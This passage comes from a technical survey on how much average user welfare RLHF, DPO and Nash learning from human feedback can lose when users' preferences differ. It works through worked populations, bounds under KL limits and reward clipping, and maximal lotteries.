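Because the utilities in this example are small, the absolute loss is only about 0.015 on a scale from 0 to 1. The same construction gives nearly the same ratio with larger utilities. If the majority values the other responses at 0.1, the minority must make up 20% of users to keep the win rates even. The average utility is then 0.199 for a and 0.080 for the others. The ratio is about 2.5, and the absolute loss is 0.119. If the majority values the other responses at 0.5, the minority must make up 46% of users, and the averages are 0.462 and 0.269. The ratio falls to 1.7, but the absolute loss rises to 0.193.

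Neither more data nor a better understanding of how people choose would avoid this loss. Gölz and colleagues assume that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the bound holds even if the rule's designer knows this and knows β. Earlier work had shown that researchers cannot always recover the groups in a mixed population from its rankings or comparisons. The new result expresses this limit as a loss of welfare.

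### When the bound applies

The bound covers every possible rule only if each user makes just one comparison. Brodkey and colleagues show that it then holds for any number of users, and even if the developer chooses each pair based on all earlier answers. In the population above, either answer is equally likely for every pair, so choosing pairs cleverly reveals nothing. The bound also holds if the model can give different users different responses, as long as the information it has about them is unrelated to their preferences.

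If each user makes two or more comparisons, the answers can contain information that win rates leave out. In the example, someone who picks a over one response is slightly more likely than average to belong to the minority, and so to pick a over another response too. If users' answers are independent given their utilities, a user who compares a with two other responses picks a both times with probability 25.6%, while any other response wins both of its comparisons 25% of the time. With enough users, a rule that used such patterns could identify a.

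Most rules do not use these patterns. Gölz and colleagues prove that the bound still holds, with any number of comparisons per user, for rules that give a Condorcet loser a probability of at most 1/m. A Condorcet loser is a response that loses the majority of comparisons against each of the others. Borda and maximal lotteries meet this condition, so the bound also applies to RLHF and NLHF.

The proof needs only a small change to the population. If the majority values the other responses at 0.0101 instead of 0.01, response a's win rate drops to 49.99% against each of them. Response a is then a Condorcet loser, although it is still worth about 2.5 times as much as any other response. A rule that meets the condition must therefore avoid the best response almost entirely. An option with higher average utility can lose a head-to-head contest when a minority strongly prefers it and a majority slightly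 prefers the alternative. The condition can thus exclude the best option, even though it seems reasonable as a safeguard because few people would want a voting system to elect an option that loses every head-to-head contest.

A similar argument covers rules that must assign a probability of at least 1 − 1/m to a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other. The version for Condorcet losers also holds when labelers rank several responses at once, as they did for InstructGPT, and the developer splits each ranking into pairs.

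The population above causes this loss even when no KL limit restricts how far training can move the model. The same lower bound applies to training with a KL limit, because distortion is the worst case over all KL limits.

### Noise when costs are distances

Noise also changes the results for metric distortion, where the costs of responses are distances. Goyal and Sarmasarkar assume that a voter's odds of ranking A above B are

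(distance to B / distance to A)^θ.

As with β, larger values of the exponent θ mean less noise. At θ = 2, a voter who is twice as far from B as from A ranks A higher with odds of four to one, or 80% of the time. This is a Bradley–Terry model based on the ratio of two distances instead of the difference between two utilities. Goyal and Sarmasarkar require the choice probabilities to stay the same when all distances double, because the metric distortion of a rule doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. The exponential form common in machine learning doesn't meet this requirement.

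With two responses and exact votes, the worst case is the earlier factor of 3. It occurs when half the voters are at A and the other half are midway between A and B but vote for B. With noise, voters at the midpoint split evenly, so B can tie only if the voters who favour it are closer to it. At θ = 2, the worst case has 41% of voters at A and 59% at a point 71% of the way to B, where they choose B 85% of the time. The average distance is then 0.414 to A and 0.586 to B, a ratio of 1.41. Goyal and Sarmasarkar show that no well-behaved deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio.

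In this model, adding noise can first reduce the worst-case factor and then increase it. For two responses, the factor falls from 1.84 at θ = 4 to 1.41 at θ = 2, then rises to 1.46 at θ = 1.2. The factor L/ℓ_β, however, keeps falling as noise increases.

With more than two responses, noise reverses much of the classical ordering of rules. The table compares the rules' metric distortion under exact rankings and under noisy rankings at θ = 2, when there are many voters.

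| Rule | Exact rankings | Noisy rankings, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 5 | at most 2 |
| Borda | 2m − 1 | constant |
| Plurality | 2m − 1 | order m |
| Plurality Veto | 3 | at least order m^(1/3) |
| Random voter's favourite | just below 3 | at least 1 + √(m − 1)/2 |

Borda's bound depends on the amount of noise. For θ above 2, it grows in proportion to m^(1 − 2/θ), which is √m at θ = 4 and approaches the classical result as θ increases. Goyal and Sarmasarkar conclude that the classical theory overstates Borda's distortion because it considers only the case of no randomness.

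The rules that do worse with noise rely on voters' first or last places. When there are many responses, each inferior one has a small chance of coming first by accident, and these chances add up. The same happens with utilities. Suppose that every user values x at 1 and each of 1,000 other responses at 0, and that β = 5. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry choices to full rankings, x comes first in only 13% of rankings. Letting a random voter choose would therefore cut expected welfare by a factor of almost 8, even though everyone agrees that x is best. Alipour and Goyal prove that the loss from this rule can grow in proportion to m. In pairwise comparisons, x still beats each other response 99.3% of the time, however many there are.

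## How much do RLHF and DPO lose when the model may change freely?

Without a KL limit, training can move the model to any policy. RLHF then produces a policy that puts all its probability on the response with the highest reward, so the welfare loss depends only on which response that is. Gölz and colleagues use this case to test whether RLHF pushes a model toward higher average utility at all.

### Why the rewards follow the Borda rule

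Suppose that both responses in each comparison are independent draws from the sampling distribution μ. The Borda score of a response x is then its chance of winning against a random draw:

BC(x) = Σ μ(y) · p(x ≻ y), summed over all responses y,

where a comparison of x with itself counts as half a win. If μ is uniform, this score ranks responses in the same order as the Borda points described earlier.

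The reward model chooses its scores to minimize the average penalty over all comparisons. At the minimum, a tiny change in any one score r(x) must leave the penalty unchanged. Halpern and colleagues work out this condition for unlimited data:

Σ μ(y) · [σ(r(x) − r(y)) − p(x ≻ y)] = 0 for every x.

Moving the win rates to the other side gives

BC(x) = Σ μ(y) · σ(r(x) − r(y)).

The right-hand side is the Borda score that the fitted model predicts for x. This score is the same increasing function of r(x) for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score has a higher reward, and the Borda winner has the highest reward.

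Zermelo found this equation before Bradley and Terry did, assuming that a single Bradley–Terry model generates the data. The ranking result doesn't need that assumption, so it also covers users who disagree. Siththaranjan and colleagues restated it for RLHF in 2023.

The result assumes ample data and a score for each response that can be adjusted independently of the others. The guarantee that Gölz and colleagues prove for finite data is informative only when the number of comparisons is much larger than 1/μ_min², where μ_min is the probability of sampling the rarest response. If that response appears once in 1,000 draws, the guarantee requires well over a million comparisons for a single prompt. Real reward models don't meet the second assumption, because they compute all their scores from shared parameters.

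Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring responses that are widely acceptable over those with strong support. It tends to choose a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and critics say this gives bland responses an advantage over distinctive ones. Full optimization also gives everyone the same response, however divided they are. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) raises this limitation for populations whose majority preferences form a cycle.

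### The upper bound

Under exact rankings, Borda's distortion is infinite. To show that noise makes it finite, Gölz and colleagues average the linearization lemma over opponents drawn from μ. Let x̂ be the Borda winner, x* the response with the highest average utility, and AvgUtil(μ) the average utility of a response drawn from μ. Then

BC(x̂) − 1/2 ≤ β(L·AvgUtil(x̂) − ℓ_β·AvgUtil(μ)),

BC(x*) − 1/2 ≥ β(ℓ_β·AvgUtil(x*) − L·AvgUtil(μ)).

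The factor L/ℓ_β enters the proof twice. It first appears in comparing the Borda winner with the average sampled response. Every comparison has one winner, so Borda scores average 1/2 under μ, and the highest score is at least 1/2. The left-hand side of the first inequality therefore can't be negative, which gives

AvgUtil(μ) ≤ (L/ℓ_β)·AvgUtil(x̂).

The factor appears again in comparing the Borda winner with the best response. Since BC(x̂) is at least BC(x*), the two inequalities combine to

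ℓ_β·AvgUtil(x*) ≤ L·AvgUtil(x̂) + (L − ℓ_β)·AvgUtil(μ).

Replacing AvgUtil(μ) with its bound turns the right-hand side into (L²/ℓ_β)·AvgUtil(x̂). The best response therefore has at most (L/ℓ_β)² times the average utility of the Borda winner. This bound is about 6.4 at β = 5 and 25 at β = 10, compared with unavoidable loss factors of 2.5 and 5, respectively.

### A population that misleads Borda

Gölz and colleagues also show that Borda really does lose more than the unavoidable factor. Their construction uses three responses and three groups of users. At β = 5, it can look like this:

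| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First minority | 2.47% | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Second minority | 1.91% | 1 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Mild majority | 95.62% | 0 | 0 | 0.011 |
| Average utility | | 0.0339 | 0.0247 | 0.0107 |

Response a has the highest average utility, about 3.2 times that of c, which has the lowest. Response a wins 50.7% of its comparisons with c and ties with b. Response c beats b in 50.1% of comparisons because the mild majority slightly prefers c.

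Now suppose b makes up 90% of the sampled responses, and a and c make up 5% each. Almost every comparison involving a or c is then against b. Response a ties those comparisons and c narrowly wins them, so the Borda scores are 50.07% for c, 50.04% for a and 49.99% for b. RLHF gives c the highest reward, so a fully optimized model produces only c.

If the developer instead samples the three responses equally often, a has the highest score, at 50.25%, and RLHF chooses correctly, even though no user's preferences have changed. Unequal sampling can happen unintentionally. If a model generates 18 wordings of b and one each of a and c, sampling uniformly from the 20 texts produces the same imbalance. Halpern and colleagues argue that such near-duplicates are common among generated responses, and that the number of variants often depends as much on how developers sample and filter responses as on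 what people want.

The loss combines two effects. First, response c ties or narrowly beats b although b is worth much more, which is the same problem as in the population whose votes carried no information. Second, response a ties with b although a is worth even more. The overall ratio at β = 5 rises to 3.48 as the majority's preference for c shrinks toward zero, with the first minority's utility for a set to the least favourable value.

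At β = 50, the second effect almost doubles the loss. In the worst case, the first minority values b at 1 and a at about 0.91, yet its members pick b 99% of the time. For a and b to tie, the second minority, which values a at 1 and b at 0, must be nearly as large as the first. Response a is then worth almost twice as much as b, because both groups value it highly. Since b can be worth 25 times as much as c, the total loss is about 47. For very large β, it approaches 2 × β/2 = β, which is why Gölz and colleagues state the lower bound as (1 − o(1))β, where o(1) vanishes as β grows.

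### Closing the gap between β and β²

These results left Borda's distortion between order β and order β². In 2026, Alipour and Goyal showed that it is order β by proving an upper bound of 2L/ℓ_β, which is close to β when β is large.

The earlier proof is wasteful because it makes opposite worst-case assumptions about the same opponents, one when bounding the Borda winner's score and another when bounding the best response's. Alipour and Goyal use a common baseline. Let S be the Borda score of an imaginary response that is worth nothing to anyone. The logistic curve is never steeper than its tangent at zero, so the Borda winner's utility can raise its score above S by only a limited amount:

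BC(x̂) ≤ S + βL·AvgUtil(x̂).

They also show that utility must raise a score by a minimum amount. Applied to the best response, this gives

BC(x*) ≥ S + βℓ_β·(AvgUtil(x*) − AvgUtil(μ)).

The second inequality holds for each user separately. If a user likes x* at least as much as the opponent, the curve lies above the straight line from 0 to 1 that defines ℓ_β. If the user prefers the opponent, the right-hand side falls below S, and a response of any utility wins at least as often as one with zero utility.

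When the two scores are compared, S cancels, leaving

ℓ_β·AvgUtil(x*) ≤ L·AvgUtil(x̂) + ℓ_β·AvgUtil(μ).

The earlier bound on AvgUtil(μ) then limits the last term to L·AvgUtil(x̂), which brings the total to 2L·AvgUtil(x̂). The best response is therefore worth at most 2L/ℓ_β times as much as the Borda winner. The two losses now add instead of multiplying, and the argument works for any sampling distribution μ.

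| β | Unavoidable loss, L/ℓ_β | Borda's distortion is at least | Upper bound (L/ℓ_β)² | Upper bound 2L/ℓ_β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 2.16 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 | 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 | 5.07 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 25.0 | 47.2 | 625 | 50.0 |

The older bound is still better for β below about 3.8. At β = 5, Borda's distortion lies between 3.48 and 5.07, and the relative gap between the bounds shrinks as β grows. In this setting, RLHF's worst case is therefore at most twice the unavoidable loss.

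A similar guarantee holds when developers take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that this step turns the Borda rule into Copeland's rule. Alipour and Goyal prove the same upper bound of 2L/ℓ_β for Copeland, and a lower bound that also approaches β. Discarding the margins of victory may change which response wins, but it barely affects the worst case when β is large.

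### When responses face different opponents

All of these bounds depend on drawing the two responses in a pair independently. If a developer chooses pairs in some other way, each response may be compared with a different mix of responses, and the link to the Borda rule no longer holds. Gölz and colleagues prove that RLHF's distortion can then be unbounded for any fixed β, even without a KL limit.

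The proof builds a chain of responses in which each one narrowly beats the one before it but has lower average utility. There are three equal groups of people, and all of them value the first response at 1/3. At β = 5, the second response is worth 0 to one group and 0.488 to each of the other two. Its average utility is lower, at 0.325, but it wins 50.9% of comparisons with the first. With each later response, the group that liked the previous one most loses all its utility, and each of the other two gains somewhat less than half of that amount.

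If nearly all comparisons are between neighbours in the chain, the learned rewards rise along it, so the last response gets the highest reward. That response's average utility can be as close to zero as desired if the chain is long enough, but the decline is slow. At β = 5, the eighth response still has an average utility of 0.19, so a very large loss requires a very long chain and an unusual choice of pairs.

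Gölz and colleagues apply these results to Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The site ranks the models by fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to the votes. Here the "responses" are the models themselves, and no KL limit applies. If the site sampled models independently for each comparison, the top-ranked model's average utility could be lower than another model's by the factors in the table. But the site shows new and highly ranked models more often, and its pairs are not drawn independently, so the guarantee does not cover its ranking.

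### Why DPO gives the same result

DPO has no separate reward model, but in this idealized setting it arrives at the same policy as RLHF. For each comparison, it applies the penalty

−log σ(λ·log(π(winner)/π_ref(winner)) − λ·log(π(loser)/π_ref(loser))),

where λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Gölz and colleagues define r(x) = λ·log(π(x)/π_ref(x)), which turns this into −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), the penalty used to train a reward model. Apart from a constant added to every score, each set of scores corresponds to exactly one policy, so finding the best policy is the same problem as finding the best scores. The solution is

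π(x) ∝ π_ref(x)·exp(r(x)/λ),

and RLHF reaches the same policy when its KL penalty has weight λ. As λ approaches zero, both methods concentrate on the Borda winner. DPO therefore has the same distortion as RLHF, whether or not users agree with one another. IPO, a related method that also trains directly on comparisons, optimizes the Borda score itself, so it too selects the Borda winner when nothing limits the policy.

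How small λ must be depends on the population. In the example where c wins, the learned rewards of c and a differ by only about 0.0013, so training at λ = 0.1 would raise the odds of producing c instead of a by 1.3%. The full loss appears only when λ is far below 0.001.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods are not always equivalent. Their theorem requires that, for every pair in the data,

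log(π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)) > −(r(winner) − r(loser))/λ,

where the winner is the response that people prefer and r is the true reward. If this fails, the reference policy favours the loser so strongly that even the optimal RLHF policy produces it at least as often as the winner. Closely contested pairs fail easily. A response that wins 51% of comparisons has a reward advantage of 0.04, so at λ = 0.1 the condition fails if the reference policy produces the loser about 1.5 times as often as the winner.

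This failure does not separate the two methods in Gölz and colleagues' model, because their substitution never relies on the condition. With ample data, both outcomes of each comparison appear in the right proportions, and DPO's training loss is smallest at exactly the policy that Yang and colleagues derive for RLHF. Both methods therefore favour the loser when the condition fails. The condition also becomes easier to meet as λ falls. At λ = 0.01, the reference policy in the same example would have to favour the loser by a factor of about 55 for the condition to fail. In the limit without a KL penalty, any reference policy that gives every response some probability meets the condition.

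The warning matters more for actual training runs, which may stop before reaching the optimum. Yang and colleagues show that DPO's loss can fall while the policy still favors the rejected response, and that the training signal weakens as this happens. They also cite two earlier findings. Fisch and colleagues found that DPO's implied rewards can grow without limit, leaving even preferred responses with almost no probability. Lin and colleagues found that these rewards generalize worse than a separate reward model when the data change. A DPO model and an RLHF model trained on the same limited data can therefore differ in average utility, even though the methods have the same worst case in theory.

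## How much does RLHF lose when the model must stay close to its starting point?

With no KL limit, RLHF loses at most twice the unavoidable factor. With a limit of zero, it loses nothing by this measure, because every method must return the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues prove that between these extremes, the loss can grow exponentially with β. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues reply in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that this happens only when the responses people compare differ greatly from those the reference policy produces. Nika Haghtalab is an author of both papers.

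### What counts as a loss under a KL limit

Distortion compares the trained policy with the best policy under the same KL limit τ. Brodkey and colleagues note that every policy is permitted once τ reaches log(1/p), where p is the reference policy's probability of producing its rarest response.

One could instead compare each trained policy with the best policy that is no farther from the reference policy than it is. Gölz and colleagues reject this definition because a method that always returned the reference policy would score a perfect 1, since that policy would be compared only with itself.

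The reference policy influences the outcome even when the rewards are exactly right. Suppose people prefer x to y 70% of the time, but the reference policy produces x only 10% of the time. RLHF with a KL penalty of weight 1 multiplies the reference odds of 1 to 9 by the reward model's odds of 7 to 3, so the trained model produces x about 21% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) treats this gap between 70% and 21% as a bias and shows that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence does not remove it. Distortion does not measure this gap, because the benchmark it uses must also stay close to the reference policy.

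A KL limit also makes the sizes of the rewards matter, not just their order. RLHF multiplies the reference policy's probability of each response x by exp(r(x)/λ) and rescales the results. The best policy within the limit has the same form, but with AvgUtil(x) in place of r(x) and a different λ that uses up the same limit. A method can therefore rank every response correctly and still use its KL allowance on the wrong changes. Gölz and colleagues call this a major technical difficulty in bounding RLHF's distortion.

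### Three responses and a tiny minority

Their exponential lower bound uses three responses. At β = 10, the population can look like this:

| Users | Share | Utility of a | Utility of b | Utility of c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny minority | 0.02% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 99.98% | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.9998 |

Response c is by far the best. Between the other two, a is worth about 500 times as much as b.

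Now suppose that the developer samples c 30,000 times as often as a or b. (As in the earlier example with near-duplicates, 30,000 wordings of c would have the same effect.) Only about one comparison in 450 million is then between a and b. Their rewards depend mostly on how often each of them beats c, which happens very rarely:

| Response | Wins over c per 100,000 comparisons, from the minority | From everyone else | Total |
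|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10.0 | 12.3 | 22.3 |
| b | 20.0 | 4.5 | 24.5 |

Almost everyone prefers *a* to *b*, but they prefer *c* so strongly to both that this barely affects how often each beats *c*. They rate *a* 0.9 below *c* and *b* 1 below it, which gives *a* fewer than 8 extra wins per 100,000 comparisons. The minority are indifferent between *a* and *c*, so for them *a* beats *c* half the time, while *b* beats it nearly every time. This gives *b* 10 extra wins per 100,000, which puts *b* ahead.

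With unlimited data and c's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are about −8.35 for b and −8.37 for a. The reward model predicts that a beats b 49.3% of the time, but the true figure is 73.1%. No single set of rewards can match all three win rates, and the fit is poor for a and b because that pair hardly ever appears in the data.

This error occurs only when users disagree and the developer samples responses unevenly. If all users had the same utilities, one set of rewards would fit every pair exactly, however often the developer sampled each response. If the developer sampled c less than about 21,000 times as often as a or b, the direct comparisons between a and b would carry enough weight to give a the higher reward.

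### A reference policy that almost never produces the best response

Without a KL limit, the error is harmless. Response c has the highest reward, so RLHF produces c and achieves the best possible average utility.

Gölz and colleagues therefore choose a reference policy that produces a and b about half the time each and c with a tiny probability ε. They set the KL limit at log 2, just enough to move all the probability from an even split between a and b to one of them. If ε is small enough, every permitted policy produces c too rarely to matter, which leaves only a choice between a and b. The best permitted policy almost always produces a and has an average utility of about 0.1. RLHF's rewards favor b, so its policy almost always produces b and has an average utility of about 0.0002, roughly 500 times lower. DPO reaches the same policy and therefore loses as much.

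The loss grows quickly with β because, when choices are less noisy, a smaller minority is enough to give b the higher reward. For large β, b gets the higher reward as long as the minority's share is above about 3.4·e^(−β) and c dominates the data. The value of a to everyone else is 1/β, which falls much more slowly as β grows. The table shows the loss that this population approaches as the minority shrinks to the smallest size that still gives b the higher reward.

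| β | Unavoidable loss | Upper bound for RLHF with no KL limit | Loss in this population with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.1 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 10 | 640 |
| 20 | 10 | 20 | 7 million |

In the same construction, the loss at β = 2 is only a factor of about 1.3, so the danger is limited to users who choose very reliably when the stakes are high.

The factor-of-500 loss also depends on having enough data to learn the wrong order. In the example at β = 10, the Borda scores of a and b differ by less than 0.001 percentage points. Reducing the standard error to the size of that difference would take roughly 180 billion comparisons for this one prompt. With a hundredth as many, the order of the two rewards would be nearly random. Training would then settle on a in about half of cases, and expected utility would be about a factor of 2 below the best, instead of 500.

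### How rare "almost never" has to be

The example requires an extreme reference policy. Response c's reward is 8.35 above b's, while b's is only 0.026 above a's, so RLHF increases reward far more by producing c than by replacing a with b.

Under a KL penalty of weight λ, training multiplies the odds of b against a by e^(0.026/λ), and the odds of c against b by e^(8.35/λ). At λ = 0.1, b becomes only 1.3 times as likely as a, but the odds of c against b rise by a factor of about 10^36. At λ = 0.005, b becomes nearly 200 times as likely as a, and the odds of c against b rise by a factor of about 10^725. Unless ε is small enough to offset this increase, the model switches to c and serves users well.

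The large loss therefore needs a λ well below 0.026, so that the model separates b from a, but above roughly 8.35/log(1/ε), so that c stays rare. Both conditions can hold only if log(1/ε) is well above 317. Solving for the RLHF policy and the best policy under a KL limit of log 2 gives these losses at β = 10:

| Probability of c under the reference policy | log(1/ε) | Loss factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 14 | 1.1 |
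| about 10^−43 | 100 | 2.0 |
| about 10^−434 | 1,000 | 22 |
| about 10^−1303 | 3,000 | 480 |

When c starts with a probability of one in a million, RLHF raises it to about 7%. Since c has ten times the utility of a, this makes up for most of the harm. When c starts at 10^−43, most of the loss comes from RLHF using nearly its whole KL allowance to raise c to 0.7%, rather than from ranking b above a. Shifting probability from b to a would have gained several times as much utility.

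The proof by Gölz and colleagues uses an unrealistically small ε. It shows that under a KL limit of 1, no policy can give c a probability above 2/log(1/ε), and then makes ε so small that even this probability is negligible. That requires log(1/ε) to be at least 2e^β, or about 44,000 at β = 10. Any positive ε is legitimate in a theorem about the worst case over all reference policies, but the example has little bearing on a reference policy that produces the best response even once in a billion attempts.

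### Pairs that are not independent

The results so far assume that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from μ. Without this assumption, RLHF's loss can be unbounded, as Gölz and colleagues showed with the chain of responses from the previous section.

The learned rewards rise along the chain. The last response is compared almost only with the one before it, and it wins more than half of those comparisons. Its reward must reproduce that win rate, so it is higher than the previous response's reward. Once that gap is fixed, the same argument applies to the second-to-last response and the one before it, and so on back to the start.

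For long chains, the loss grows only with the square root of the chain's length. At β = 5, a tenfold loss requires more than 200 responses, and a hundredfold loss requires more than 20,000.

The exponential example depends on a tight KL limit and a reference policy that rarely gives the best response. In the chain example, the harm comes entirely from how the responses are paired. The reference policy is uniform, the KL limit allows every policy, and the developer samples all responses about equally often, except the two at the ends of the chain, which appear half as often.

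### The reply from Oko and colleagues

Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that their exponential bound relies on a large difference between μ and π_ref, and they leave open how much RLHF can lose when the two are equal. Oko and colleagues answer this for a version of RLHF that clips the rewards to a limited range. They prove that when μ = π_ref, its distortion is of order β, which matches the unavoidable loss up to a constant factor.

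When the distributions differ, the loss depends on B, an upper bound on the log density ratio between them. If one distribution produces some response a million times as often as the other, B must be at least log(1,000,000), or about 14. Oko and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on distortion for several ranges of regularization strength. In a range they call representative, distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors.

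*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* concludes that exponential loss is not a basic property of RLHF. Because B is a logarithm, even a large mismatch in sampling frequencies adds only moderately to the bound. The paper's plain-language summary says that mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but that diverse preferences alone don't usually cause RLHF to break down.

The three-response population supports the claim that the loss depends on a mismatch between the reference policy and the comparison data. If the developer draws its comparisons from the reference policy, which produces a and b half the time each and almost never c, nearly every comparison between different responses is between a and b. Response a wins 73.1% of these, and its reward is about 1 higher than b's, so RLHF correctly chooses a. If the developer instead changes the reference policy to match the data, the policy produces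 c more than 99.99% of the time, and users are well served before preference training begins.

The two results are also numerically consistent at β = 10. If B bounds the ratio in both directions, response c determines it, because the data contain c almost all the time and the reference policy produces it with probability ε. B is then log(1/ε), the middle column of the earlier table. To lose a factor of 480, B must be about 3,000, so βB is 30,000, far more than the actual loss. (The ratio for a and b is much smaller: the reference policy produces each of them about 15,000 times as often as the data do, which has a logarithm of 9.6.)

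### What clipping and regularization contribute

Mismatch isn't the whole explanation, though. In another case of the same construction, β is 20, the minority is 2 users in 100 million, a is worth 0.05 to everyone else, and c is so common in the data that only comparisons with it affect the rewards of a and b. The reference policy produces c with probability e^(−1000), so B is 1,000 and βB is 20,000. Yet under a KL limit of log 2, unclipped RLHF loses a factor of about 2.5 million. Hidden logarithmic factors could not account for this gap at every β, because the B needed in this example grows only about as fast as β², while the loss grows exponentially. A bound of order βB must therefore also depend on clipping, on the strength of regularization, or on both.

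Clipping can help by removing small differences between very low rewards. Suppose that, in the example at β = 10, the developer takes every reward that is more than 5 below the highest and raises it to exactly 5 below. Responses a and b then have the same reward, so training doesn't change how likely they are relative to each other. The model's average utility is at least 0.05, and the loss falls from a factor of 500 to about 2.

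But the same floor would also erase a correct difference in reward. If the minority were half as large, a would have the higher reward without clipping, and RLHF would choose it. With the floor, the model would still produce b half the time. The position of the range also matters, and rewards have no natural zero point to fix it. A ceiling that lowered c's reward toward those of a and b would make c less attractive without correcting the error between a and b.

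Clipping also limits how far training can move the model. Since the trained policy does at least as well as the reference policy on the reward minus the KL penalty, *Style-Debiased DPO* derives a bound that can be written as

D_KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ (average reward of π − average reward of π_ref)/λ.

If all rewards lie within a range of width W, the divergence is at most W/λ, and the odds between any two responses change by at most a factor of e^(W/λ). *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) states the divergence bound as proportional to 1/λ.

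Developers already clip rewards to reduce reward hacking, in which a model exploits weaknesses in the reward model to score well without improving. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) lists clipping and rescaling among the existing defences. A clipping range chosen to reduce reward hacking may not keep distortion low.

Regularization strength has a separate effect from clipping. With a heavy penalty, such as λ = 1 in the example at β = 10, b becomes only about 3% more likely than a, so the wrong order does little harm. With a very light penalty, the model switches to c. Significant harm occurs only at values of λ in between, and there are no such values unless c is extremely rare.

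In practice, the strength of the KL penalty varies a great deal. According to RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, the first work to apply RLHF to language models adjusted the penalty during training instead of fixing it. The lecture also shows a public run of the open model OLMo-2-7B with the penalty set to zero. The distortion bounds do not apply to that run because its rewards came from tasks with checkable answers. But a developer who trained on comparisons with zero penalty would be in the setting without a KL limit, where no reference policy can force a choice between a and b.

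### Whether the distributions match in practice

The reference policy is typically the model after supervised fine-tuning (*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, 2026). If a developer draws both responses in every pair from that model, independently and without filtering, μ equals π_ref. InstructGPT's comparisons came close to this, since labelers ranked responses from the team's own models.

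When comparisons are reused from other models, the compared responses may not match those the model being trained produces. If a small model learns from comparisons collected for much stronger ones, the data may consist mainly of excellent answers that the small model almost never produces, like c in the example. The responses it can produce would appear rarely, and would mostly lose to much better answers. The reward model would then have little evidence about which of these responses users prefer.

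The probability ratio between two models can also be much larger for whole responses than for single tokens. If the other model assigns each token of a 500-token response 1.5 times the probability that the reference model does, the ratio for the whole response is 1.5^500. The logarithm of that ratio is about 203, so B would have to be at least about 203 even though no single token looks unusual. At β = 5, βB would then exceed 1,000, which makes the guarantee too weak to be of much use.

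This probably overstates the problem, because many different texts are worth the same to users. In the idealized theory, responses with equal utility get equal rewards, so one can merge them into a single response, as Gölz and colleagues do with the copies of c in their proof. The ratio for a merged group is an average of its members' ratios, so it can't exceed the largest and may be far smaller. A reference model may give a particular answer from another model a probability of 10^−400 but produce an equally good one one time in ten. It then matters whether the reference model ever produces answers of that kind. But a real reward model may score equivalent texts differently, and then merging is no longer exact.

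Collecting new comparisons during training can keep the data close to what the model currently produces. One protocol from Brodkey and colleagues, designed for a different training method, draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the remaining responses. If a developer used it for RLHF, common responses would be compared with a different mix of responses than rare ones would, so the guarantees that rely on independent draws from μ would not apply. Votes reused from Chatbot Arena might not reflect what the model currently produces, since the responses come from many models, and the guarantees might not cover them either, since the site does not pair those models independently.

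Mismatch also causes errors that distortion does not measure. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) distinguishes a mismatch in prompts from a mismatch in policies. The distortion results fix a single prompt, so they cover only the mismatch in policies. With one prompt, a real reward model must still extrapolate to responses unlike those in its data, and it can misjudge them even if all users agree.

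Mismatch also helps explain why DPO's training signal can weaken while the model is still more likely to produce the rejected response. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* points out that DPO measures progress relative to the reference policy. Suppose the reference policy makes the rejected response e^50 times as likely as the preferred one, and training has reduced this ratio to e^20. With a KL weight of 0.1, DPO gives the pair less than 5% of the maximum weight, even though the model is still far more likely to produce the rejected response.

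## Which rule achieves the smallest worst-case loss?

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) has a distortion of at most L/ℓ_β, and no rule can guarantee less. Gölz and colleagues prove this upper bound for every reference policy, KL limit and sampling distribution. NLHF works directly with win rates, whereas RLHF fits a score to each response.

### Maximal lotteries

For a single prompt with no KL limit, NLHF finds a maximal lottery. Halpern and colleagues credit this voting rule to Kreweras, with later systematic work by Fishburn. It uses the margin of each response over each other one, which is the share of choices it wins minus the share it loses:

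M(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x) = 2p(x ≻ y) − 1.

Maximal lotteries can be defined by a game in which two players each choose a distribution over responses and draw one response from it. If they draw x and y, the first player gains M(x, y) and the second loses the same amount. A maximal lottery is a distribution with the highest guaranteed average payoff, whatever the opponent does. This guaranteed payoff is zero because both players have the same options and one's gain is the other's loss, so a maximal lottery at least ties with every other distribution.

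If one response wins a majority against each of the others, the maximal lottery always produces it. Sometimes no such response exists, even though every user is consistent. Suppose users vote exactly as follows:

| Share of users | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | a | b | c |
| 35% | b | c | a |
| 25% | c | a | b |

Response a beats b with 65% of the votes, b beats c with 75%, and c beats a with 60%, so the margins are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In a cycle of three, the maximal lottery gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, here 50% for a, 20% for b and 30% for c. Against an opponent who always plays a, the lottery gains an average of 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 from drawing c and loses an average of 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 from drawing b. Its gains and losses also cancel against an opponent who always plays b or always plays c.

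With the same votes and no KL limit, RLHF produces only b if the developer samples the three responses equally often, although the maximal lottery gives b the lowest probability. Response b has the highest average win rate because its large win over c outweighs its loss to a.

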